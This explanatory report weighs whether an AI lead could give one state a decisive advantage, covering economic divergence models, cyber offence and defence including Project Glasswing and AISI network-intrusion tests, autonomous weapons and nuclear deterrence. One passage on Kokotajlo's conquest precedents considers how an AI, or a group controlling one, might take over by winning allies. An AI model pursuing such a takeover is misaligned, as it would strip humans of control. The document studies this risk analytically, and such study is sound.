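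A race to claim space might also turn a moderate advantage into an overwhelming one, if a country with 60 percent of world output could claim more than 90 percent of the solar system. Davidson is unsure whether arriving first would help that much. It might if machines in space could build copies of themselves. If the number of machines doubled every month, a six-month head start would give the leader 64 times as many as its rival. But the leader would keep that advantage only if the rival left the machines alone and accepted the leader's claims. Countries that expected to lose everything would have a strong reason to interfere, although Davidson suggests that the leader might persuade them that it would respect their independence.

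Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and buildings, before competitors caught up. He estimates that others own about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, which is roughly what he expects soon after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion by then. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely, but later decided it was more plausible after a software intelligence explosion. Governments would also have to allow the company to grow this large.

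### The RAND model of decisive economic advantage

In Davidson's equation, larger economies always grow faster, so the gap widens by assumption. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the research organization RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma asked when a lead would widen and when it would close. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as one that economic feedback keeps widening until nothing the follower can do restores the balance in time to matter. The definition doesn't require the leader to be able to conquer anyone, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn its wealth into political or military control.

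The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is (technology), how widely they use it (deployment), and how much equipment they have to run it on (hardware). Each gap is a logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- Change in technology gap = λ<sub>x</sub> × technology gap + β × deployment gap
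- Change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ<sub>z</sub> × deployment gap
- Change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λ<sub>h</sub> × hardware gap

The three λ values show how fast each gap would grow or shrink on its own. A negative value means that the gap closes as the follower copies and invests. At −0.14, it halves in about five years. A positive λ<sub>x</sub> means that better AI speeds up the invention of still better AI, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. The other letters describe how one advantage contributes to another.

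| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | "Stable gap" case |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ<sub>x</sub> | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| λ<sub>z</sub> | How the deployment gap affects its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| λ<sub>h</sub> | How the hardware gap affects its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| β | How much using AI helps to improve it | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
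| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

Sytsma shows that a lead can widen even when λ<sub>x</sub> is negative, so an intelligence explosion is not necessary. If there is plenty of hardware, the lead widens when

βρ > λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>

The left side describes a loop in which wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI leads to wider use. The right side describes how fast the technology and deployment gaps would close on their own. Both λ values are negative here, so their product is positive. When the loop is stronger than the forces that close the gaps, even a small lead keeps growing.

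A shortage of hardware breaks this loop, because the leader can't use its better AI more widely without more chips and electricity. Sytsma therefore adds a penalty to the deployment equation when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and lets only the AI that countries can actually run contribute to learning. But a richer leader can buy more hardware, run more AI, learn from it and become richer still. If investment responds quickly to profits, the lead then widens when

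βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ)

In the case that Sytsma calls a "stable gap", whether the lead widens or closes depends on hardware. With plenty of hardware, βρ is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.0225, so the lead widens. With a shortage, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.015, so the lead closes. The equations imply that the gaps would eventually take about 32 years to halve, so the lead looks stable over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates.

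Plentiful hardware probably wouldn't last in this case, because the deployment gap would soon outgrow the hardware gap and trigger the penalty. This usually happened in Sytsma's simulations too. But the penalty depends on the difference between the two countries, not on whether either has run out of chips. A leader with idle data centres could therefore face a shortage in the model but not in reality.

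### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity.

The lead eventually closed in about 20 percent of the runs, whatever the length of the head start. In 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. To reach that ratio, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. If the two then had equal populations and the leader spent 10 percent of its output on AI hardware, that spending would be ten times the follower's annual output.

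Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion. Those runs took about ten years on average to reach the gap. Of the runs that reached it without an intelligence explosion, 80 depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and only two depended solely on the loop between use and improvement.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times its income. The more effective policy was a broad attempt to deny the leader advanced chips, supplies and infrastructure. In its strongest form, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 11.5 percent of those with one. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented that gap in 19.3 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion and 0.8 percent of those with one. Starting early enough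 raised the success rate of strong denial to about a quarter in the cases with an intelligence explosion.

The 92.8 percent figure comes from only about 80 runs and assumes that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income controls something the leader badly needs. But in the present competition over chips, the United States both leads and imposes the restrictions.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

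The simulations can give the impression that an early lead will probably become overwhelming, largely because of the range Sytsma chose for λ<sub>x</sub>. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 percent of that range is above zero. In the model, every positive value makes a lead widen, so well over half of the runs had to diverge, whatever the other values were.

Runs with a positive λ<sub>x</sub> were far more likely to reach a hundredfold gap. About 2,500 runs probably had a positive value, and 1,942 of them (roughly 78 percent) reached that gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82 did (between 5 and 6 percent), and the lead closed in more than half. If only 10 percent of the draws had been positive, and the results within each group had stayed the same, about 13 percent of all runs would have reached a hundredfold gap instead of about half.

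The top of the range matters even more when rivals have comparable AI. Sytsma calculated it by assuming that only the leader has automated its AI research. He supposed that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays exclusive to the leader after copying. This gives a λ<sub>x</sub> of about 0.5. If the follower also automates its research and gets a similar speed-up, little of the advantage is exclusive and λ<sub>x</sub> should be much lower.

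Calling a run "divergent" can also overstate the leader's advantage. Over a quarter of all runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, and in these the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. Many pairs of rich countries already differ by that much. These leads were still growing, but hardly any government would call them decisive.

Some runs also gave the leader a huge advantage from the start. With average values and fast investment, the leader would have about seven times the follower's income before any feedback if its head start were 24 months, and about 1.6 times if it were six months. The shorter head starts are closer to the measured gaps between Chinese and American AI, though those gaps are between models, not whole economies.

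Sytsma notes that the model also leaves out trade in goods and services, and assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can keep it under control. It also assumes that followers copy at a constant proportional rate. If they copied faster as the gap grew, as he suggests they might, some leads would stop widening at a large but finite size. Other changes, such as immigration into the richer country, could favour the leader. The model is more useful for identifying what would make a lead grow than for estimating how likely it is to grow.

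### What happened after earlier technologies

For centuries, most economies grew at similarly slow rates. Industrialization then made some countries far richer than others, a change that historians call the Great Divergence. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could cause a second one. It also describes the past 25 years as a "great convergence", in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. The gap between early and late industrializers lasted for generations before many of the late industrializers began to catch up.

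Early data on AI show a divide mainly between rich and poor countries. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) combined estimates of which jobs AI can affect with employment figures from 141 countries, and found that Europe and Central Asia were 50 percent more exposed to AI than sub-Saharan Africa. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that AI could affect growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Use follows a similar pattern. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the country's population would suggest, while people in India used it about a quarter as much as theirs would. Anthropic warned that AI might reverse the recent economic convergence between rich and poor countries.

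These differences could leave poor countries far behind, but they do not suggest that one rich country will outgrow the others. The Council of Economic Advisers reported that seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. Americans accounted for only 19 percent of traffic to ChatGPT, an American product.

The council also collected forecasts of how much AI will add to the economy, most of them covering about ten years. They range from about 1 to 45 percent. Even if the United States got the full 45 percent and everyone else got nothing, its share of world output would rise only from 25 to about 33 percent. A gain of 7 percent, the forecast from the bank Goldman Sachs, would raise it to about 26 percent. Neither is close to the 50 percent that the country would need to outgrow everyone else.

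All these forecasts assume that AI replaces only part of human work. The council mentions a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, close to Davidson's scenario, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45 percent a year. But the council largely leaves AGI out of its own analysis, so despite its title, the paper doesn't estimate whether the most powerful kinds of AI would cause a second divergence.

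### Why many economists expect modest growth

Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, expects AI to help raise American productivity growth from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year. He does not expect the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for, 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. An extra percentage point a year for 20 years would make the American economy about 22 percent larger than it would otherwise be. If no other country benefited, its share of world output would rise from 25 to about 29 percent.

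Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of companies have learned to use AI well and gained a lot from it. Most have hardly begun, and some are less productive for now because they hired people to work out how to use it. He expects the gains to spread, even if the models stop improving. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more doubtful. He told Yicai that AI did not explain American productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and that growth had slowed in 2026.

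Economists at the Federal Reserve also found little effect so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, describe a boom in data centres and rapid adoption of AI, though most companies still used it lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent rise in productivity mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Patterson (2026), in *AI's Economic Winners*, considers it impossible to say with much confidence which countries will gain most.

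Evidence about current AI can't settle what would happen if machines did all the work. In the example of the two blocs, the larger bloc's share rises by only three percentage points in the first five years, so a government that looked only at shares might not notice the change until late. The larger bloc's growth rate would be an earlier sign, since it rises from 6 to 8.6 percent over the same period. The productivity figures that Mihov and the Federal Reserve economists examined do not yet show an acceleration due to AI.

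## Conventional and cyber conflict when both sides have advanced AI

A country could gain a decisive advantage without first outgrowing everyone else if its AI let it win a war or cripple its rivals' computers. Whether a rival with comparable AI could prevent that depends partly on how hard it is to defend against each kind of attack.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance describes how easy attacking is compared with defending. For wars over land, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1, and a country could hold off a somewhat richer enemy. If the balance is 1 to 3, even a poorer country could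 be a serious threat.

Each kind of conflict has its own offense-defense balance. Stealing a government's files may be much easier than protecting them, while occupying the country remains extremely hard. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the term for how much damage an attack does, or for how difficult or inconvenient the attack is. A country could therefore be winning in cyberspace by one of these measures without getting any closer to dominating its rival.

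A simple cost ratio also leaves out scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the outcome often depends on how much both sides invest, as well as on the ratio between them. A side that wins by spending $3 million against $1 million might not win by spending $6 million against $2 million. In 1940, Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that France had not extended along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have closed the gap, leaving Germany's extra divisions no easy way around. AI and robotics could increase the scale of conflict far more than twofold, because copying software costs little and some robots may become very cheap.

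### Attackers gain first, then defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe built two simple models to show how this works. In the first, an army can attack at any of ten points along a front, and the defender does not know which. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and only one unit of force fits at each point. The defender spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker fills as many points to capacity as it can.

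In the second model, both sides search for flaws in the same software. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it. If there are ten flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number that the attacker can use is

A × (10 − D) / 10

Neither A nor D can be more than ten. When both sides invest equally, the models give these results:

| Investment by each side | Attacking force that breaks through | Software flaws the attacker can use |
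|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first, extra investment by both sides mostly helps the attacker, because the defender has left many gaps. Later, the defender covers so much that few gaps remain. With five units each, the defending army has half a unit at every point, which is just enough to stop a full attacking unit.

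The same lead can therefore be very valuable or worthless. If there are ten flaws, an attacker that finds five while the defender finds one can expect to have 4.5 usable flaws, five times as many as an attacker that finds one. But if the defender has found all ten, a hundred times as much computing power gives the attacker no usable flaws. In the ratio version of the contest success function, by contrast, a five-to-one advantage is worth the same at every level of spending.

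The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but companies change their programs constantly. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage in the long run only if they could find a large majority of flaws, and find them faster than programmers created new ones.

### When both sides find the same flaws

The model also assumes that each side searches at random. At low levels of investment, the two sides then rarely find the same flaws, so a defender's discoveries leave the attacker with nearly as many flaws to exploit. The security researcher Eric Rescorla made a similar argument in 2005, when people did most of the searching. But two equally capable AI models would probably find many of the same flaws, especially if one had learned from the other's answers.

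Suppose the attacker and defender find flaws in exactly the same order. If each finds five, the attacker has no usable flaws, instead of the 2.5 in the table. If the attacker finds six and the defender five, the attacker has one. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that overlap favours the defender. Overlap also makes the outcome depend heavily on who searches first and who finds more flaws.

In their model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to confirm the flaw, write and test a repair, and install it on every affected machine. If both sides find the same ten flaws today and the defender can repair two a week, the attacker can use at least one of them for five weeks. Faster AI does not shorten that period unless it also speeds up the repairs. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3 showed when it worked backwards from Firefox's security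 fixes.

Defenders also have to invest in security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) assumes that leading technology companies will do so, but not that other organizations will. An army with excellent security may still depend on a small water company or parts supplier that has not updated its computers for years.

### What early access to Claude Mythos Preview was worth

In April 2026, one company had a large lead in this kind of search. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model found, without human guidance, nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic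 described in detail.

Anthropic limited access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A hostile government with the same model could have kept the flaws secret and used them.

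Defenders with early access soon found more flaws than they could fix. By 22 May, according to an update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious and confirmed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. The Cloud Security Alliance, which included less serious flaws, counted 97 confirmed repairs out of 1,596 reports.

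The security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that so few of the flaws had been patched, and he complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic explained that publishing details early would put users at risk, that maintainers normally get 90 days before disclosure, and that it had probably missed some repairs. But it also admitted that the reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

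Organizations that control their own code patched flaws faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers used a weaker Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average includes only flaws already patched, it understates how long patching takes.

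By the autumn, software makers were patching far more flaws. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched over a thousand in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But users still have to install the patches. Even hackers linked to governments often got in through flaws that the victims could already have patched.

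### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform cyber conflict within months. Attacks had not risen noticeably by September, although software makers were releasing patches at record rates. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

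The AI-driven attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, partly because attackers could use capable open models. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the NCSC, ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change.

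This is good evidence about the attacks most organizations currently face. It is weaker evidence about what a major power could do in a war, because a government that was exceptionally good at breaking into its rivals' networks would want to save that ability for an emergency. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations.

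Tests of the newest models are more worrying. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had switched off the anti-hacking safeguards used in public versions. The same day, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organizations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

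NCSC experts see reasons for either attackers or defenders to gain. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use AI more freely because an attack either works or fails, which gives an automated system clear feedback. Defenders often cannot tell whether they have succeeded. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that defenders' mistakes can also shut down the systems they are protecting, so a person has to approve each action. But in its annual review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the structural advantage because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. Both views fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern of attackers gaining first, since Chismon is mainly describing the near future.

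### A window of several months

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3 was still far behind at hacking in July, but its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched an Anthropic model newer than Mythos Preview. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro from 4 November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Early access therefore gave its holders a temporary lead, and GPT-6 Astra may have created another. The evidence does not show that such a lead is enough to gain a decisive advantage. The attacker would have to achieve something lasting before its rivals repaired their systems or caught up. Shutting down a country's electricity for a week could cause terrible harm, but the country would still have its army, and engineers would start restoring power immediately. The attacker would also reveal some of the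 security flaws it had been saving for later use.

States already attack each other's computers without gaining that kind of control. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and the organizations that support it in the year to May 2026. It believed states were behind about 75 percent of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A coordinated attack in wartime could do far more damage, especially if it disabled an opponent's weapons or stopped its AI projects. Neither the tests nor the attacks of 2026 show whether such an attack could succeed against a prepared state.

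Comparable AI also makes it riskier to keep software flaws secret for later use. Rival countries use much of the same software, so a government that hides a flaw leaves its own hospitals and companies exposed. It has more reason to repair the flaw if the rival's AI is likely to find it within a few months than if it expects to stay far ahead for years.

Defence may be harder in other fields. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. In that case, AI would not protect either side, even if one had the better system. Both would be more vulnerable, rather than one dominating the world.

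### Autonomous weapons

RAND's *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2025), by Burdette and colleagues, considers how AI might affect four choices or contests in conventional war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. AI that can fly an aircraft removes the need to train a pilot for each one, so an army could use large numbers of cheap machines. AI can search images and signals for hidden ships or missile launchers, but the other side can use AI to manage decoys and create false signals. Equal AI does not guarantee a draw in these contests, because one side's task, such as hiding or finding, may be easier than the other's.

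In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis of missiles, larger numbers seem to favour the attacker throughout. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of destroying it. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, which is 2.5 out of 10 or 25 out of 100. With 100 missiles, the ship is probably lost, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. Firing enough interceptors to block every path might not work, because they would get in each other's way.

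Drones might be different because a defending drone can hover, coordinate with others and sometimes deal with several attackers in turn. A large enough defensive swarm might let little past it to the target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. If it is true, growing swarms would first make ships and bases more vulnerable and later make them safer, though a country could lose a war before then.

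Drones need factories as well as good software, so a country with slightly worse AI but far more factories could have the larger swarm. Soldiers and commanders also have to practise with new weapons and learn when to trust them. Simulations can speed this up, though an enemy will try things the simulations left out.

The Mark 14 torpedo, which American submarines used in the Second World War, often ran too deep or failed to explode, partly because the navy had done very little realistic testing before the war. The navy took almost two years of fighting to fix all the main faults. AI might have spotted some of the design mistakes, but crews would still have had to fire real torpedoes to be sure they worked.

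### Unforeseen "wonder weapons"

A leader might avoid these long contests by inventing something its rivals cannot stop. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre and Predd of RAND discuss such "wonder weapons", including a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not respond with a cyberattack of its own. Nobody can rule out such a weapon, and a superintelligence might think of possibilities that people have missed.

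Some of these weapons may still be predictable. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that early superintelligence would probably first develop technologies that people already expect within 20 to 50 years, and only later reach completely unfamiliar ones. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, though he did not know how they would work. A leader would also have reason to use the first weapon good enough to win, since waiting for a better one would give rivals time to catch up.

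Turning an idea into a working weapon may take large amounts of power and slow physical experiments, and the armed forces have to fit the weapon into their existing equipment and plans. It may also fail the first time anyone uses it outside a laboratory. The Manhattan Project needed enormous factories to produce enough material for a few bombs, even after physicists had worked out that a bomb was possible.

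Secrecy makes testing harder. pimpale distinguishes weapons that a country can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only if nobody knows about them. A large test might reveal a weapon of the second kind, but attacking with an untested weapon would be a huge gamble. Even a large test would not always give rivals much warning. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later.

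A rival with comparable AI could search for the same weapon and for defences against it. This ability would protect the rival less if the weapon works at once and the defence takes years to build. For a small lead to be decisive, the leader would have to find the weapon, build enough of it and use it successfully before the rival did the same or found a way to counter it. A weapon made entirely of software would avoid most of the production delay, which is one reason cyberattacks feature so often in these scenarios.

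### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Kokotajlo thinks history shows that a small group can win without an overwhelming advantage in technology. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he points to three men who took over large territories or important trade routes in the early sixteenth century with very few soldiers. He suggests that an AI, or a small group that controls one, might likewise not need to be vastly more advanced than everyone else.

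Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and brought down the Aztec Empire, which had millions of people, in little more than two years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, although an Inca army of tens of thousands was nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque, the governor of Portuguese India, took Goa in 1510 and the rich port of Malacca a year later, with about 1,200 men. Portugal had only about a million people.

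Disease explains part of the Spanish victories. In June 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the new emperor before Cortés returned in 1521. In Peru, an epidemic, probably of a European disease, had killed Atahualpa's father and helped start a civil war that had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. But disease cannot explain Albuquerque's success, because the people of India and Malacca did not lack immunity as the Aztecs and Incas did.

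Local allies mattered in all three cases. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside the Spaniards at the siege of Tenochtitlan. Pizarro found allies among peoples who resented Inca rule, and a local privateer named Timoji helped Albuquerque take Goa. Describing these victories as a few hundred men against an empire therefore omits most of the people on the winning side. Kokotajlo can reply that the ability to win allies was part of the invaders' advantage, and that an advanced AI might be very good at it.

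The invaders also knew more than their opponents. Pizarro could copy Cortés, who had taken the Aztec emperor prisoner, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of Mexico. Governments today know that a leader in AI might try to dominate them, so they have a reason to help each other resist, though fear or bribery might still divide them.

The technology gap in the Americas was also enormous. The Spaniards had steel swords and armour, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, and their opponents had none of these. Even so, the Aztecs defeated the Spaniards in 1520, and the last independent Inca state survived until 1572. A lead of a few months in AI resembles this gap only if progress becomes extraordinarily fast.

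The Portuguese in Asia had a smaller lead and won less. Their opponents also had steel, horses and guns. The Portuguese used heavily armed ships to seize ports and tax trade, but they did not conquer the large inland states. The Sultanate of Bijapur, which lost Goa to Albuquerque, lasted until 1686. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, and Chinese workshops were soon making copies of Portuguese cannon.

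## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and neither did the empires and ports that the Spanish and Portuguese attacked. A nuclear-armed country can destroy an invader's cities even while its own army is losing, so a leader in AI could not dominate Russia, China or the United States without overcoming that threat. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome it by using better sensors to find the nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether he is right, and they think this question matters more than which country builds AGI first.

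### Why a weaker state can resist a stronger one

A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. If an enemy destroyed 90 of a country's 100 missiles, the other ten could still destroy several of the enemy's cities, and few governments would start a war if they expected such losses. Deterrence therefore depends less on how many weapons a country has than on whether some of them, and someone able to order their use, would survive an attack.

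The United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues Russians care about most, even though its economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and its conventional forces are far stronger. This is because Russia can always respond with steps that raise the risk of nuclear war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave this example in March 2026 on the podcast 80,000 Hours, in a discussion of whether AI could end nuclear deterrence. He added that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's wealth, yet can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes.

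The political scientist James Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. In his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poor country can outbid a rich one in this auction if it cares more about the outcome, as a government fighting for its survival probably would. More chips and factories do not make a country more willing to lose its cities, so even a country whose economy had outgrown the rest of the world's could not safely invade North Korea.

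This protection covers only what a country would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with far better AI could win such wars much more often. They think that if China had that advantage, the United States could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those without a nuclear-armed ally would not have this protection.

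### Finding and destroying every weapon

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once (which strategists call a "splendid first strike"), disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and by coordinating large numbers of underwater drones. A defender could respond with jamming and with decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or keep its submarines in well-guarded waters near home. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that countries could move them to large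 lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. The attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, because one that survived could carry as many as 200 warheads.

One side can gain a temporary advantage in this search. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But Winter-Levy says that even then the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

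Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which are easier for AI to find. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than human analysts can examine, and AI could search all of it for vehicles of the right shape, size and speed. But a defender can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks or drive the real ones faster. These measures don't require advanced AI, so even a rival far behind in AI could use them. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that a defender with advanced AI could also insert false images into an enemy's satellite data or make underwater drones behave like missile submarines.

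A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier. The most detailed argument that AI could make such an attack work is *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* by Govind Pimpale, who also wrote *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Pimpale points out that most weapons in peacetime sit in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose locations the attacker knows, leaving only a few submarines at sea to find. A country that feared such an attack could keep more of its submarines and trucks on the move, though that is expensive.

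### How certain an attacker would have to be

If an attacker has probability *p* of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, its probability of destroying all of them is *p*<sup>100</sup>.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 0% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

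In this case, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher would still be more likely than not to suffer retaliation. The defender can also make the task harder by building more launchers. If it has 300, an attacker with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one has only a 74 percent chance of destroying them all.

Real failures are correlated. A software fault could send hundreds of the attacker's missiles off course, or one kind of decoy could fool its AI everywhere. In the extreme case, where either every attack succeeds or every attack fails, a 99 percent success rate per launcher means a 99 percent chance of destroying all 100. But in the remaining 1 percent of cases, the attacker faces an intact arsenal instead of one or two surviving launchers.

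Shared mistakes also limit how much better AI can help. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the rival has found a way to fool the attacker's sensors completely. If better AI raises the success rate against each launcher from 99.9 to 99.99 percent when the sensors work, the overall chance of success rises only from about 81 to 89 percent. The attacker would have to discover the trick to do much better. It cannot rehearse the attack against the real weapons, so its estimates must come from simulations, which may contain the same mistake.

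Nuclear strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons. Most academics think it does, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. The American government has long held that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities would be very different from losing 20. If leaders accept that argument, AI could make a first strike more tempting without making it perfect. But they would still have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on the output of an untested system. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI to have located all of China's weapons.

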